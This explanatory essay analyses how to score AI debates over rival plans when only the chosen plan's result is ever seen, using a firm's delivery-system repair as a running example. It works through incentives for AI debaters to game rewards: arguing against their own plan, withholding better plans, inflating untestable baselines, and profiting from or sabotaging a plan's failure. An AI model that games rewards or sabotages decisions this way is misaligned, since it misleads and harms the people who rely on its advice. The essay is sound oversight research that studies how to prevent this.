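# Scoring AI debates over actions when only the chosen action's outcome is seen

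## How a debate over actions works and which outcome goes unseen

Debate is a method for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot easily check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, and training rewards the debater the judge favours. Researchers have mostly studied debates over questions with a known answer. A debate can also be about an action. The debaters then argue for rival plans, the judge picks one, and somebody carries it out. The chosen plan's outcome, seen some time later, could be used to score the debaters, but nobody learns what the rejected plan would have led to (its counterfactual outcome). This makes debates over actions harder to score than debates over facts.

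### The 2018 protocol

The method comes from *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI. It addresses a limit of human feedback. A person who cannot do a backflip can still tell a good one from a bad one, so human ratings can train a robot to do it. But in other tasks, the flaw in an answer is too subtle for the rater to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, the first could reply that the supposed flaw is harmless, and they could continue until the dispute reaches something the rater can settle.

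Two debaters see a question and each states an answer; the two answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "favour whoever gave the most useful true information". The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater gains exactly what the other loses, so each tries to maximise its chance of winning. Training uses self-play. One model can play both sides, so as it gets better at arguing, it also faces a tougher opponent. After training, users can skip the debate and take the opening answer.

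Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. If so, the best strategy for both sides should be to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical matter and support it with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computation can decide only fairly easy problems alone. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the much larger class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory and no time limit.

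In the paper's worked example, two debaters argue about where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The debate follows this single line of argument and ignores other considerations, such as beaches and temperatures, on the assumption that strong debaters will have steered it to the point that matters. The judge then decides. If the choice is Bali, the traveller will find out whether the passport arrives in time, but not how a trip to Alaska would have gone.

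Actions were part of the idea of debate from the start. The paper's abstract describes debating "a question or proposed action". For a system that acts in steps, such as a robot, the paper suggests one debate per action, since the robot can only work out each action after taking the previous one. It leaves that extension to future work. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and Hilton, 2025) considers debate as a way to train an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, where the concern is that the agent might sabotage the work.

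### Why a plan has no answer key

The 2018 paper reports one experiment, in which two debaters see an image of a handwritten digit and each commits to a claim about which digit it is. They take turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small image classifier that sees only those pixels. With six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels picked by the debaters, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. The experimenters could compute these figures because every image came with a single label that shows whether each debater's claim is correct.

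Later work keeps this feature. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran debates on nine sets of questions, where each question offered the correct answer and a wrong one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems with test cases and grid puzzles with a hidden solution. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes their 2019 experiments with human debaters. It lists having clearly one right answer among the properties of a good physics question, and it reports trouble with questions for which a reasonable case for a second answer turned up. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as a contest between models defending opposite labels. If one label is right, the other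 is wrong, so knowing the right label is enough to score both debaters.

Two plans might both work or both fail, so learning that one failed doesn't show whether the other would have worked. Carrying out the first also usually destroys the conditions needed to try the second. Irving and colleagues remark that agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. The result of a rejected plan is hidden in the same way. The debaters can still argue about the odds, but no later event will show the judge what would have happened.

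### Two repairs and one result

Suppose a firm's delivery system is failing and the firm can carry out one of two repairs, plan A or plan B. One debater argues for A and the other for B. The judge picks a plan, and the firm carries it out and checks after 90 days whether it worked. Plan A's true chance of success is 0.6 and plan B's is 0.7, so B is slightly better, but the judge knows neither number.

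Statisticians have a notation for this. Write Y(A) for the result that plan A would have if the firm carried it out, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and Y(B) for the result that plan B would have. These are the potential outcomes. Write D for the decision, which is either A or B. The firm observes Y(D), the result of the plan it chose. Rubin (2008), in *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis*, traces the idea to Jerzy Neyman's work on randomised experiments in 1923, and gives a formula for the observed result that carries over directly:

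Y(D) = W · Y(A) + (1 − W) · Y(B)

Here W is 1 if the judge picks A and 0 if the judge picks B. One of the two terms is always multiplied by zero, so each case yields only one potential outcome. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Rubin also warns against working with the observed result alone, because it mixes facts about the options with the process that selected one of them. This warning applies to debate because the judge's verdict selects the option, and both debaters try to influence that verdict.

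*Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) spells out two of the assumptions behind this notation. Both potential outcomes exist before anyone chooses, and neither depends on how the choice is made. For the firm, the second assumption means that plan B would do equally well whether the judge picked it after a brilliant argument or by tossing a coin. That could fail if, for example, engineers work harder on a repair they have heard defended well. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) points out that comparing identical twins would reveal the missing outcome if the treatment were the only difference between them. The firm can't make such a comparison because it has only one delivery system.

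If the judge picks B, Y(A) is never observed. Y(B) is observed only after 90 days, so there is nothing to score until then. Y(B) is also noisy, because a plan with a 0.7 chance of success fails three times in ten even when nobody chose badly.

The firm has all three problems at once, but they can occur separately. Forecasts of next year's rainfall can't be scored until the year is over, but then every forecaster can be scored. An investor who picks one of two listed shares gets a noisy result but can still look up the price of the other. A driver who takes the left road at a fork soon learns exactly how long it is, but learns nothing about the other road.

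### Paying for the verdict or for the result

Debate as originally proposed avoids all this by never using Y(D). *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) explains why with a deliberately extreme example, in which someone asks an AI system how to secure a healthy climate a century from now. In principle, one could follow the advice for 100 years and then decide whether to reward the system, but that is probably too slow for training, and following bad advice for that long would do a lot of harm. In a debate, the system that convinces the user gets its reward immediately.

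This is a verdict reward, which depends only on which debater the judge favoured. It can be a plain win or loss, or it can be graded. For example, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, polled an AI judge eight times per debate and split the reward by share of votes. Either way, the reward for both debaters is fixed as soon as the judge decides.

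An outcome reward instead uses Y(D), the later result of the chosen plan. Its advantage is that no argument can make a broken delivery system work on day 90. A verdict reward, by contrast, favors whatever persuades this particular judge, so a slick case for plan A can earn as much as a sound case for plan B. But even with an outcome reward, the arguments still determine D, and therefore which plan is tested. In a factual debate, an answer key would give a training signal about both sides. Here the firm has one number for scoring both debaters, and it describes only the chosen plan.

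### Where the debaters' sides come from

It also matters whether the debaters chose their positions. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to be free to argue for anything, including the same answer, so that none would earn a reward for defending an assigned falsehood. But in their experiment they assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie, and many later experiments also assign sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had models argue for the right answer exactly half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instructs debaters not to concede.

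Other designs loosen this. In the "open debate" of Kenton and colleagues in 2024, one debater chooses the answer it prefers and the other is assigned the opposite one. Elasky and colleagues go further by having a proposer write its own solution and a critic decide whether to agree. Everitt and colleagues describe the setup closest to a debate over actions, in which each system proposes its own plan.

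When sides are assigned, the debater given plan A has the weaker case by chance, and its side is no evidence of what it believes. Any score based on results will partly reflect the assignment. When debaters propose their own plans, the reward also shapes what they propose, and a system might be good at finding repairs but poor at defending them, or the reverse. If both propose B, the debate has no rejected plan, though repairs that neither debater thought of remain untried. A critic who only objects to a plan is in effect arguing for leaving the delivery system as it is, which is also a plan, and its result goes unseen if the firm goes ahead.

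With an answer key, researchers can at least measure how often a debater prefers the correct answer. In the 2024 experiments, debaters did so on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Nobody can compute this figure for the firm's debaters from the results of the chosen plans alone.

### What one failure of plan B shows

Suppose the judge picks B, and on day 90 the repair has failed. This seems to support the debater who argued for A, but how strongly depends on what plan A would have done in the same 90 days. The success chances, 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, leave that almost entirely open. Each column below keeps those chances the same but makes a different assumption about how the two results are related.

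| | Results unrelated | A fails whenever B fails | A works whenever B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both would succeed | 42% | 60% | 30% |
| Only A would succeed | 18% | 0% | 30% |
| Only B would succeed | 28% | 10% | 40% |
| Neither would succeed | 12% | 30% | 0% |
| **Chance that A would have worked, given that B failed** | **60%** | **0%** | **100%** |

The middle column fits a case where whatever makes B fail, such as the bankruptcy of a supplier that both repairs need, would make A fail too. In the right-hand column, the repairs have opposite weaknesses, so A would certainly have worked where B failed. In all three columns, the firm sees the same thing, that it chose B and B failed. Even in the right-hand column, B was the better choice given what anyone could have known beforehand.

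More data of the same kind would not reveal which column is true. In *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit*, which is about medical treatments rather than AI debates, Gabriel, Sachs and Jensen (2023) stress that without strong, untestable assumptions, even a perfect randomised trial cannot identify the probability that one option beats the other in the same case.

B's failure is weak evidence that A has the better odds. A judge might know that one plan has a 0.6 chance of success and the other 0.7, but not which is which. B fails with probability 0.4 if it is the weaker plan and 0.3 if it is the stronger. After seeing B fail, the judge should raise the probability that A is the better plan from 50% to 0.4/0.7, or about 57%. In this example that small update is in the wrong direction, because B is the stronger plan.

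People tend to let an outcome affect their judgment of a decision more than it should. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3, telling them the odds that the decision maker had faced. A physician's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients scored 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the stated odds were the same.

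Baron and Hershey allow that results are fair evidence when the decision maker knew things the evaluator does not, especially if the decision maker has a motive to mislead. The judge is in roughly the evaluator's position, since the debaters may know far more about delivery systems and both want to win. So the result on day 90 deserves some weight, but taken one case at a time, it will count against the right choice in three in ten cases where the judge picks B.

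## Paying debaters by the result of the chosen plan

The simplest outcome reward gives the chosen plan's advocate +1 and the rival −1 if the plan works, and swaps the signs if it fails. Debaters can then no longer rely on scoring by arguing persuasively for a bad plan. But how much a debater stands to gain from having its plan chosen does not depend on which plan is better.

### What winning is worth

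Call the two chances of success pA and pB, and the two advocates debater A and debater B. If the judge picks plan A, debater A gets +1 with probability pA and −1 otherwise, which averages 2pA − 1. If the judge picks plan B, debater B averages 2pB − 1, so debater A averages the negative of that, 1 − 2pB. Debater A's gain from having its own plan chosen is the difference:

(2pA − 1) − (1 − 2pB) = 2(pA + pB − 1)

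Swapping the letters gives debater B's gain, which is the same. The formula contains the sum of the two chances but not their difference.

The firm's repairs have chances of 0.6 and 0.7 of working. Debater A expects 0.2 if the judge picks plan A and −0.4 if the judge picks plan B. Debater B expects 0.4 if the judge picks plan B and −0.2 if the judge picks plan A. Each debater therefore gains 0.6 by winning, so debater B has no stronger motive to win even though its repair is better.

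Now suppose both repairs are unlikely to work, with a 0.3 chance of success for plan A and 0.4 for plan B. The gain becomes −0.6. Debater A expects −0.4 if the firm tries plan A and +0.2 if it tries plan B, while debater B expects +0.4 and −0.2. Each debater now wants the firm to carry out the rival's repair, so each argues against its own. Hard problems tend to have only repairs that are unlikely to work, and they are the problems on which a firm most needs good advice.

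A judge who knew that both repairs would probably fail could read such a debate in reverse, but the judge doesn't know the chances. When debater A admits that plan A has a serious flaw, it could be speaking honestly or trying to get plan B tried so that it fails. The firm can also reverse the debaters' incentives by accident. If it relaxes its definition of success from "no faults in 90 days" to "most orders arrive on time", both chances might rise from around 0.35 to around 0.65, and each debater would go back to defending its own plan, although the repairs haven't changed. If the chances are 0.2 and 0.8, neither debater gains anything from having its own plan chosen, so neither has a reason to influence the judge, even though the choice matters a great deal.

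Replacing +1 and −1 with other numbers would not help, as long as the scoring stays zero-sum. Let u be debater A's expected score when the judge picks plan A, and v its expected score when the judge picks plan B. Debater B's expected scores are then −u and −v. Debater A gains u − v from winning, and debater B gains −v − (−u), which is also u − v. A zero-sum rule can change the size or sign of this gain, but it can't give the debater with the better plan a stronger incentive to win than its opponent.

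Under a verdict reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, winning is always worth 2 more than losing. The outcome rule multiplies this difference by pA + pB − 1. When the two chances add up to more than 1, debaters who know them therefore face the same contest as under the verdict reward, but with lower stakes and a noisier score. The result on day 90 gives neither debater a new reason to be honest about which repair is better. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) finds a related conflict when one of the two contestants also makes the decisions. If that contestant cares only about looking better informed than its rival, it may choose badly.

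### When debaters write their own plans

All this takes the plans as given. If debaters propose their own, pA is partly debater A's doing, and the outcome rule does some good. Let q be the probability that the judge picks plan A. Debater A's expected score is then

q × 2(pA + pB − 1) − (2pB − 1)

Raising pA by 0.1 adds 0.2q to the score. A better plan therefore raises the score only in proportion to its chance of being picked, so debater A still has to weigh the plan's soundness against its appeal.

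Suppose debater B has proposed its repair, which works with probability 0.7, and debater A can propose either of two others. The first is a dull repair that also works with probability 0.7 and that the judge would pick 40% of the time. The second works with probability 0.6 but sounds better, and the judge would pick it 60% of the time. The dull repair gives debater A an expected score of −0.08 and the appealing one −0.04, so debater A proposes the weaker repair. If the appealing repair had only a 0.5 chance of working, it would score −0.16, and debater A would go back to the dull one. A verdict reward would favor the appealing repair however unlikely it was to work, because that reward depends only on how often the judge picks it.

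Long shots cause a problem here too, in a different form. Suppose debater B has proposed a repair with a 0.4 chance of working, and the best repair debater A can find has a 0.5 chance. Debater A expects a payoff of 0 if the judge picks its own repair and 0.2 if the judge picks debater B's. So debater A does best by withholding its repair and proposing something the judge is sure to reject. The firm then carries out debater B's repair without hearing of the better one.

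### Subtracting a guess about the rejected plan

One fix is to compare the chosen plan with the rejected one. Let b be an estimate of the rejected plan's chance of success. The winner gets the observed result minus this baseline, Y(D) − b, and the loser gets b − Y(D). Setting b = 1/2 and doubling the scores gives the original rule.

If b were always exactly right, debater A would expect a score of pA − pB whichever plan the judge picked. With the firm's repairs that is −0.1, so debater A would have nothing to gain from swaying the judge, but a debater who proposed a better plan would get full credit for it even if the judge turned it down. Another version scores only the winner and gives the loser zero. Winning would then lose debater A 0.1 and gain debater B 0.1, so only the debater with the better plan would want to win, which is what the firm is after.

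The firm doesn't know b, however, and the easiest place to get it is the debate. Suppose each debater states its own plan's chance of success, and the firm uses the loser's statement as the baseline. If the judge picks plan B, an honest debater A expects 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. If it claims 0.95 for plan A instead, it expects 0.95 − 0.7 = 0.25. Nobody carries out plan A, so no result can contradict the claim. If the judge picks plan A, the score doesn't use debater A's claim. Overstating therefore never lowers a debater's score by itself.

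If the winner describes the rejected plan instead, it has a reason to lie in the opposite direction. Debater B would say plan A has a 0.1 chance of success and expect a reward of 0.6 instead of the 0.1 it had earned. Asking the judge for the estimate doesn't solve the problem either, since the judge's view of plan A comes largely from the same two debaters.

Inflated claims also restore the incentive to lose. If the debaters claim cA and cB for their own plans, each one's gain from winning is pA + pB − cA − cB, which is zero when both are honest. If pA + pB is 1.3 and both claim 0.95, the gain is −0.6, so each debater does better if their own plan is not tried.

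*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives a similar example about an idealised reasoner. An agent can take $5 or $10, and it uses a betting market to estimate what each choice would bring. One very rich trader bets that taking the $10 would bring almost nothing, so the agent takes the $5. Bets about the $10 are void unless the agent takes it, so the trader keeps its money and can do the same thing next time.

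People respond to untestable baselines in much the same way. Some electricity companies pay customers for using less than they otherwise would have, an amount nobody can measure directly. *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (2020) mentions customers who switched on all of a stadium's lights in the daytime to raise their chance of a large rebate. Forest carbon credits pay for preventing deforestation that would have happened without a project. According to the University of Cambridge, sellers have oversold these credits tenfold, although many of the projects reduce deforestation. David Coomes, a co-author of the study behind that figure, blames biased baselines and flexible modelling.

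### Why accuracy scores favour predictable plans

If claims about the rejected plan are worthless, the firm could score only what the debaters say about the chosen one. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, work out what such a score can achieve, starting with a single expert. In their model, which has no judge, debate or AI system, a person who has to act (the principal) asks an expert which action to take and what will happen if she takes it. She follows the recommendation, sees the outcome, and pays the expert by a formula announced beforehand. The formula can use the prediction and the outcome, but not what another action would have led to. It is called proper if the expert maximizes his expected pay by recommending the action he thinks best for her and predicting its outcome honestly.

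The natural first attempt is to use an ordinary proper scoring rule, which scores forecasts so that honest reporting gives the best expected score. The best known is Brier's rule from 1950. An expert who says a repair will work with probability r scores 2r − r² − (1 − r)² if it works, and 2(1 − r) − r² − (1 − r)² if it fails. If the true chance is p, the expert does best by reporting r = p, and the average score is then p² + (1 − p)².

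This works well for forecasts of things the principal can't affect. Here, however, the expert also picks which forecast to make by recommending a plan. An honest expert scores 0.58 on average for plan B, which has a 0.7 chance of working, and 0.52 for plan A. A third repair with only a 0.05 chance of working would score 0.905, because the expert could confidently predict its failure. So an expert who cares about this score will recommend the useless repair and forecast it honestly. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's more extreme example, the best action leads to one of m equally likely outcomes, which gives an honest expert a score of 1/m, while a bad action leads to one bad outcome for certain, which gives a score of 1.

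In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) applies the same point to paid advice from language models. If the principal always follows the advice and sees only the chosen action's outcome, the advice determines which outcome it is scored against, and the usual argument for proper scoring fails.

### Scores as shares in the project

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a formula that must reward the best recommendation can reward very little else about the outcome. It can give the expert a strict incentive to report the recommended action's expected value but not, for example, the variance of its results. Any bonus for getting the variance right would tempt the expert to recommend actions whose variance is easy to state.

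They also show that, apart from some degenerate cases and rewards for predicting what the principal herself will learn, every proper rule amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Each share pays, say, $1 for every unit of value the principal gets. The simplest rule gives the expert a fixed number of shares. The expert then wants whatever the principal wants, but his stated forecast has no effect on his pay.

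To get the forecast as well, the principal can sell shares at rising prices. In one of their examples, leaving aside the parts that concern the principal's private evidence, an expert who reports an expected value of m receives

m × Y(D) − m²/2

This payment equals the expert's profit from buying m shares as the price climbs steadily from 0 to m. He should stop buying when the next share costs as much as it is worth to him, so the number he buys reveals his estimate. Recommending plan B and honestly reporting 0.7 earns him 0.245 on average. Recommending plan A earns 0.18 if he reports honestly, but only 0.135 if he exaggerates his estimate to 0.9, because he overpays for the extra shares. The useless repair that did well under Brier's rule earns about 0.001.

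The number of shares can never be negative. An expert with a negative number would gain when the project lost value, and would recommend the worst action he could find.

### No profit from failure

Oesterheld and Conitzer study whether having more than one expert, as a debate does, loosens the restriction. They allow almost any arrangement in which several experts with private information interact, the principal acts, and each expert receives a payment. They call an arrangement truthful if it has an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone) in which the principal takes the best action given everything the experts know. They find that when information is "generic", each expert's payment in a truthful arrangement must still be a proper decision scoring rule from that expert's point of view. So no expert may hold a short position, meaning a stake that gains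 value when the project fails.

An expert's information is generic if his private evidence could support any belief about what each action would lead to and what the other experts have seen. So whatever the others have said, he might know something that overturns it.

Without this condition the ban can fail. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's counterexample, the first expert has a 50% chance of learning for certain which action is best. When he does, the principal always follows his advice. The second expert then has no influence on the choice, so the principal can safely use Brier's rule to pay him for predicting the outcome. By the same reasoning, she could let the second expert bet on failure, provided he had no way to cause it.

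The +1/−1 rule always breaks the ban. When the judge picks plan B, debater B's score is 2Y(B) − 1, which is two shares in plan B minus a fixed fee. Debater A's score is 1 − 2Y(B), a short position of two shares. Any zero-sum rule that uses the result has this problem, because if one debater's score rises with success, the other's must fall. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes zero-sum competition over forecasts instead, which creates different incentives.

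How far the theorem applies to AI debaters depends on what they can check. Two copies of one model that have read the same documents do not have generic information, since neither knows much that the other doesn't. Debate relies on this overlap to let one debater expose the other's lies. Oesterheld and Conitzer's principal can't verify a report, but a debater may be able to point to the page of the manual that refutes its rival. So the theorem shows that scoring alone can't guarantee honesty, and that a judge is easiest to mislead when one debater knows something nobody else can test, but it doesn't prove that every zero-sum debate over actions must go wrong. The perverse incentives in the 0.3 and 0.4 case follow directly from the payoffs, without the theorem.

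A short position becomes more dangerous if its holder can affect the project after the decision. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, point out that an in-house prediction market on whether a product will launch may reward employees for sabotaging the launch. They study mechanisms that avoid such incentives, and show that with n participants these can cost the principal on the order of n times as much in the worst case. Larger payments matter less in AI training, where the reward is a number and not money, but sabotage could be a greater concern if the model that argued against plan B later helps to install it.

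### Giving both debaters a share

The straightforward way to respect the ban is to pay both debaters Y(D), whoever wins. Debater A's gain from having its own plan chosen is then pA − pB, and debater B's is pB − pA. These are the gains under the three rules:

| Reward | Chances 0.6 and 0.7: debater A | Debater B | Chances 0.3 and 0.4: debater A | Debater B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
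| Result of the chosen plan, zero-sum | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| One share each | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Only the shares make both debaters prefer the better plan, whether the plans are promising or poor. A debater who proposes plans also has no reason to hide a good one.

The weakness of this reward is that the debaters don't have to disagree. If the firm assigns debater A to plan A and both debaters believe plan B is better, debater A's best move is to concede. That is fine when they are right. But if they share a mistaken belief, as two copies of one model easily might, the judge never hears the argument for plan A that could have exposed the mistake. Under a verdict reward, one debater always has a reason to make that argument.

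Debaters also have less reason to look for flaws. Suppose finding a defect in plan A would raise the judge's chance of picking plan B from 50% to 80%. Finding it would raise debater B's expected reward by 0.6 under the verdict reward, 0.18 under the zero-sum outcome rule and 0.03 with one share. The firm could make the share twenty times larger, but that would also multiply the effect of luck on the debater's reward by twenty.

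Oesterheld and Conitzer study this question of effort in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*. Their experts have to pay for information, and the principal doesn't know what it costs them. Because each expert receives only a fraction of the project's value, each values information less than the principal would. In their model, the contract with the best worst-case guarantee gives each of n experts 1/(n + 1) of the profit. With two experts, each gets a third, and the principal falls short of the ideal arrangement by at most two-thirds of that arrangement's expected profit. This guarantee assumes that the experts settle on a good equilibrium. If the information is valuable only when every expert investigates, there may be another equilibrium in which nobody does, since no expert gains by being the only one to try.

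Shares also pay experts who contribute nothing. In a prediction market, a trader can expect to earn a lot by correcting a bad price but nothing by agreeing with the current one. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that decision scoring rules can't reproduce this in generic situations. An expert must get the same expected score from any two pieces of evidence that lead him to expect the same results, even if one overturned the principal's choice and the other told her nothing new. In the firm's case, a debater who repeats what the judge already believed gets as much credit for a working delivery system as the one who found the decisive flaw. Oesterheld and Conitzer's way around this is to set each expert's share in advance according to how useful his information is likely to be, but the firm would then need to know which debater tends to be useful.

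Experiments with language models give some idea of how much it matters whether debaters compete or cooperate, although none of them paid debaters by the result of a plan. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of models look for errors in another model's answers. They told some pairs to win, some to reach agreement, and some to add missing evidence and accept the other side's correct points. Over ten runs, a pair made up of GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B scored 62.1 when competing, 82.1 when seeking agreement and 83.5 when collaborating, on a measure that mainly reflects how many errors a method catches. GPT-4o mini alone scored 81.0. Competing debaters made up evidence and overstated their confidence. Debaters who sought agreement dropped disagreements that the judge needed to hear, and strong models sometimes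 gave up correct answers to match a weaker partner.

*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) likewise reports that models under competitive pressure exaggerate their contributions and attack their peers. Both studies applied this pressure through instructions rather than training, so they show how models behave when told to compete. Models trained with a reward may learn to behave differently.

Other evidence supports keeping an opponent. Elasky and colleagues compared a proposer facing a critic with a single model arguing unopposed. The critic helped a weak judge tell right answers from wrong ones in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. One requirement for this benefit was that the critic could classify answers better than a judge who had seen only the opening argument. A scheme that gives such a critic little reason to speak would lose the benefit.

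A firm might try to have both by giving each debater a share of size s and adding a bonus v for winning the verdict. Debater A's gain from winning is then s(pA − pB) + v, which is v − 0.1s for the firm's repairs. Debater A will still argue for the worse repair unless the share is more than ten times the bonus. If the share is that large, debater A again wants to lose, so it has no more reason to argue than it had without the bonus. The bonus can keep both sides arguing only if the firm accepts that one side wants the worse plan to win.

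Debaters may also have a stake that the firm never gave them, such as a habit of defending their own proposals left over from earlier training. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studies experts with a stake of this kind. In his example, a mayor must choose between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor can restore honesty with a payment that offsets the forecaster's interest in the hall, if she knows how large that interest is. If she knows it only roughly, Boutilier can still bound how far the forecaster will distort the forecast. The mayor's job is easier than the firm's, though, because she sees the weather whichever venue she picks.

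A larger share can outweigh such a stake, but it can't offset a debater's influence on how the firm measures success. Della Penna gives a condition for advice to stay honest: the adviser's expected loss from misleading the principal must exceed its private stake in the decision plus 2Lε. Here L is the range of the payment, and ε is the most by which the adviser's report can shift the probabilities of the recorded result. With a share of size s, debater A loses 0.1s by steering the firm to the worse repair, and L equals s. If A's report can shift the recorded success rate by five percentage points, 2Lε is also 0.1s, and in the worst case A's incentive to be honest is gone. Increasing s raises the loss and 2Lε equally, so the only remedy is to keep the debaters away from the measurement on day 90.

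## Scoring debaters' forecasts when only one plan is carried out

The firm could reward the debaters for how well they predict the chosen plan's outcome, rather than for how well the plan works. Each debater states the probability that plan A will work if the firm carries it out, and the same for plan B. The judge uses these probabilities to pick a plan, and on day 90 the firm scores both debaters' forecasts for that plan only.

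Economists and computer scientists have studied this arrangement as a way to get advice from human experts. The experts in their models submit numbers and don't argue, and none of the results come from debates between language models.

### What a proper scoring rule rewards

If a debater gives a plan a chance r of working, the two best-known proper scoring rules pay:

- Log score: ln r if the plan works, ln(1 − r) if it fails
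- Brier score: 1 − 2(1 − r)² if the plan works, 1 − 2r² if it fails

These are the same Brier scores as before, written more simply.

If a debater believes the true chance is p and reports r, its expected log score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). The slope with respect to r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = p, so reporting p gives a higher expected score than any other report. This makes the rule strictly proper. Under a rule that is merely proper, a lie can score as well as the truth in expectation. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) points out that paying an expert $5 whatever happens is proper but gives the expert no reason to be accurate.

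Strictly proper scoring rules penalize small lies very lightly. Under the Brier score, reporting r when the true probability is p adds 2(p − r)² to the expected penalty. This is 0.5 for a forecast off by 0.5, but only 0.02 for one off by 0.1.

Like the Brier score, the log score favours predictable events. An honest forecaster expects a score of −0.325 on an event with a 0.9 chance of happening and −0.693 on the toss of a fair coin.

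### Talking down the better plan

Suppose a judge consults a single forecaster and simply picks the plan with the higher forecast. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule can then guarantee both that the judge picks the better plan and that the forecast for it is honest. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to specify which outcomes are good.

In their example, which Hudson repeats, the better plan has a 0.5 chance of success and the worse one 0.25. If the forecaster is honest, the judge picks the better plan and the expected log score is ln 0.5, or −0.693. If the forecaster instead gives the better plan a 0.2 chance and stays honest about the worse one, the judge picks the worse plan and the expected score rises to 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75, or −0.562. The score rises because the worse plan will probably fail, which makes its outcome easier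 to predict. The false forecast is never scored because the better plan is not carried out.

Switching to another symmetric rule wouldn't help. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) proves that, for a broad class of scoring problems, an honest forecaster's expected score is a convex function of its belief, so its graph curves upwards. If the rule also treats success and failure alike, the graph is lowest at 0.5 and rises equally on both sides. The forecaster therefore has an incentive to favour whichever plan has a chance of success further from 0.5.

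With two plans, a single forecaster prefers the better one exactly when their chances of success add up to more than 1. The +1/−1 outcome reward has the same threshold. If plan A's chance is 0.6 and plan B's is 0.7, the forecaster is happy for the firm to choose plan B. If the chances are 0.3 and 0.4, it would rather the firm chose plan A, and can bring this about by claiming that plan B's chance is below 0.3.

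In the 2025 version of the paper, Hudson gives a medical example. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients with a predicted risk of death above 70%. One type of patient dies 90% of the time without the extra care and 20% of the time with it. If the unit asks for a forecast under each treatment, the forecaster scores best by predicting 90% without extra care and something even higher with it. The unit then withholds the care, and the forecaster earns the score for a 90% risk, which is better than the score for a 20% risk.

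Since debaters respond to each other, the firm might instead pay each one for improving on the forecast before it. Hanson's original 1999 proposal for decision markets works this way. Traders revise a public forecast for each action in turn, and the organiser voids all bets on the actions not taken. Chen and colleagues show how this fails, using the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind 2/5. The last expert to speak believes that solar's chance is only 1/3 and agrees with the forecast for wind. If the expert reports this honestly, the company picks wind and the expert earns zero, having not improved the wind forecast. If the expert reports 1/3 for solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar and the expert expects to earn 2/9 under the Brier score. Similarly, debaters scored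 on how much they improve the judge's opening estimates would want the firm to carry out the plan that the judge had been most wrong about, whether or not it was any good.

### Picking at random and dividing by the odds

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, found a remedy. The judge picks the plan at random. The odds can lean heavily towards the plan with the better forecast, but every plan must have some chance. The firm then divides each score by the probability with which the judge picked that plan, its propensity. Write d(A) and d(B) for the two probabilities, and s(A) and s(B) for the scores that a forecaster would expect if the firm tried each plan. The forecaster's expected reward is

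d(A) × s(A)/d(A) + d(B) × s(B)/d(B) = s(A) + s(B)

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by shifting them. It expects the same reward as if the firm could carry out both plans and score both forecasts, so it does best by being honest about both. (Statisticians use the same division to estimate how untried options would have performed.)

Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If the assistant is more likely to mark some questions than others, students will neglect the less likely ones. But if every question has some chance of being marked, and the less likely ones count for proportionally more when they are marked, each student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had marked everything.

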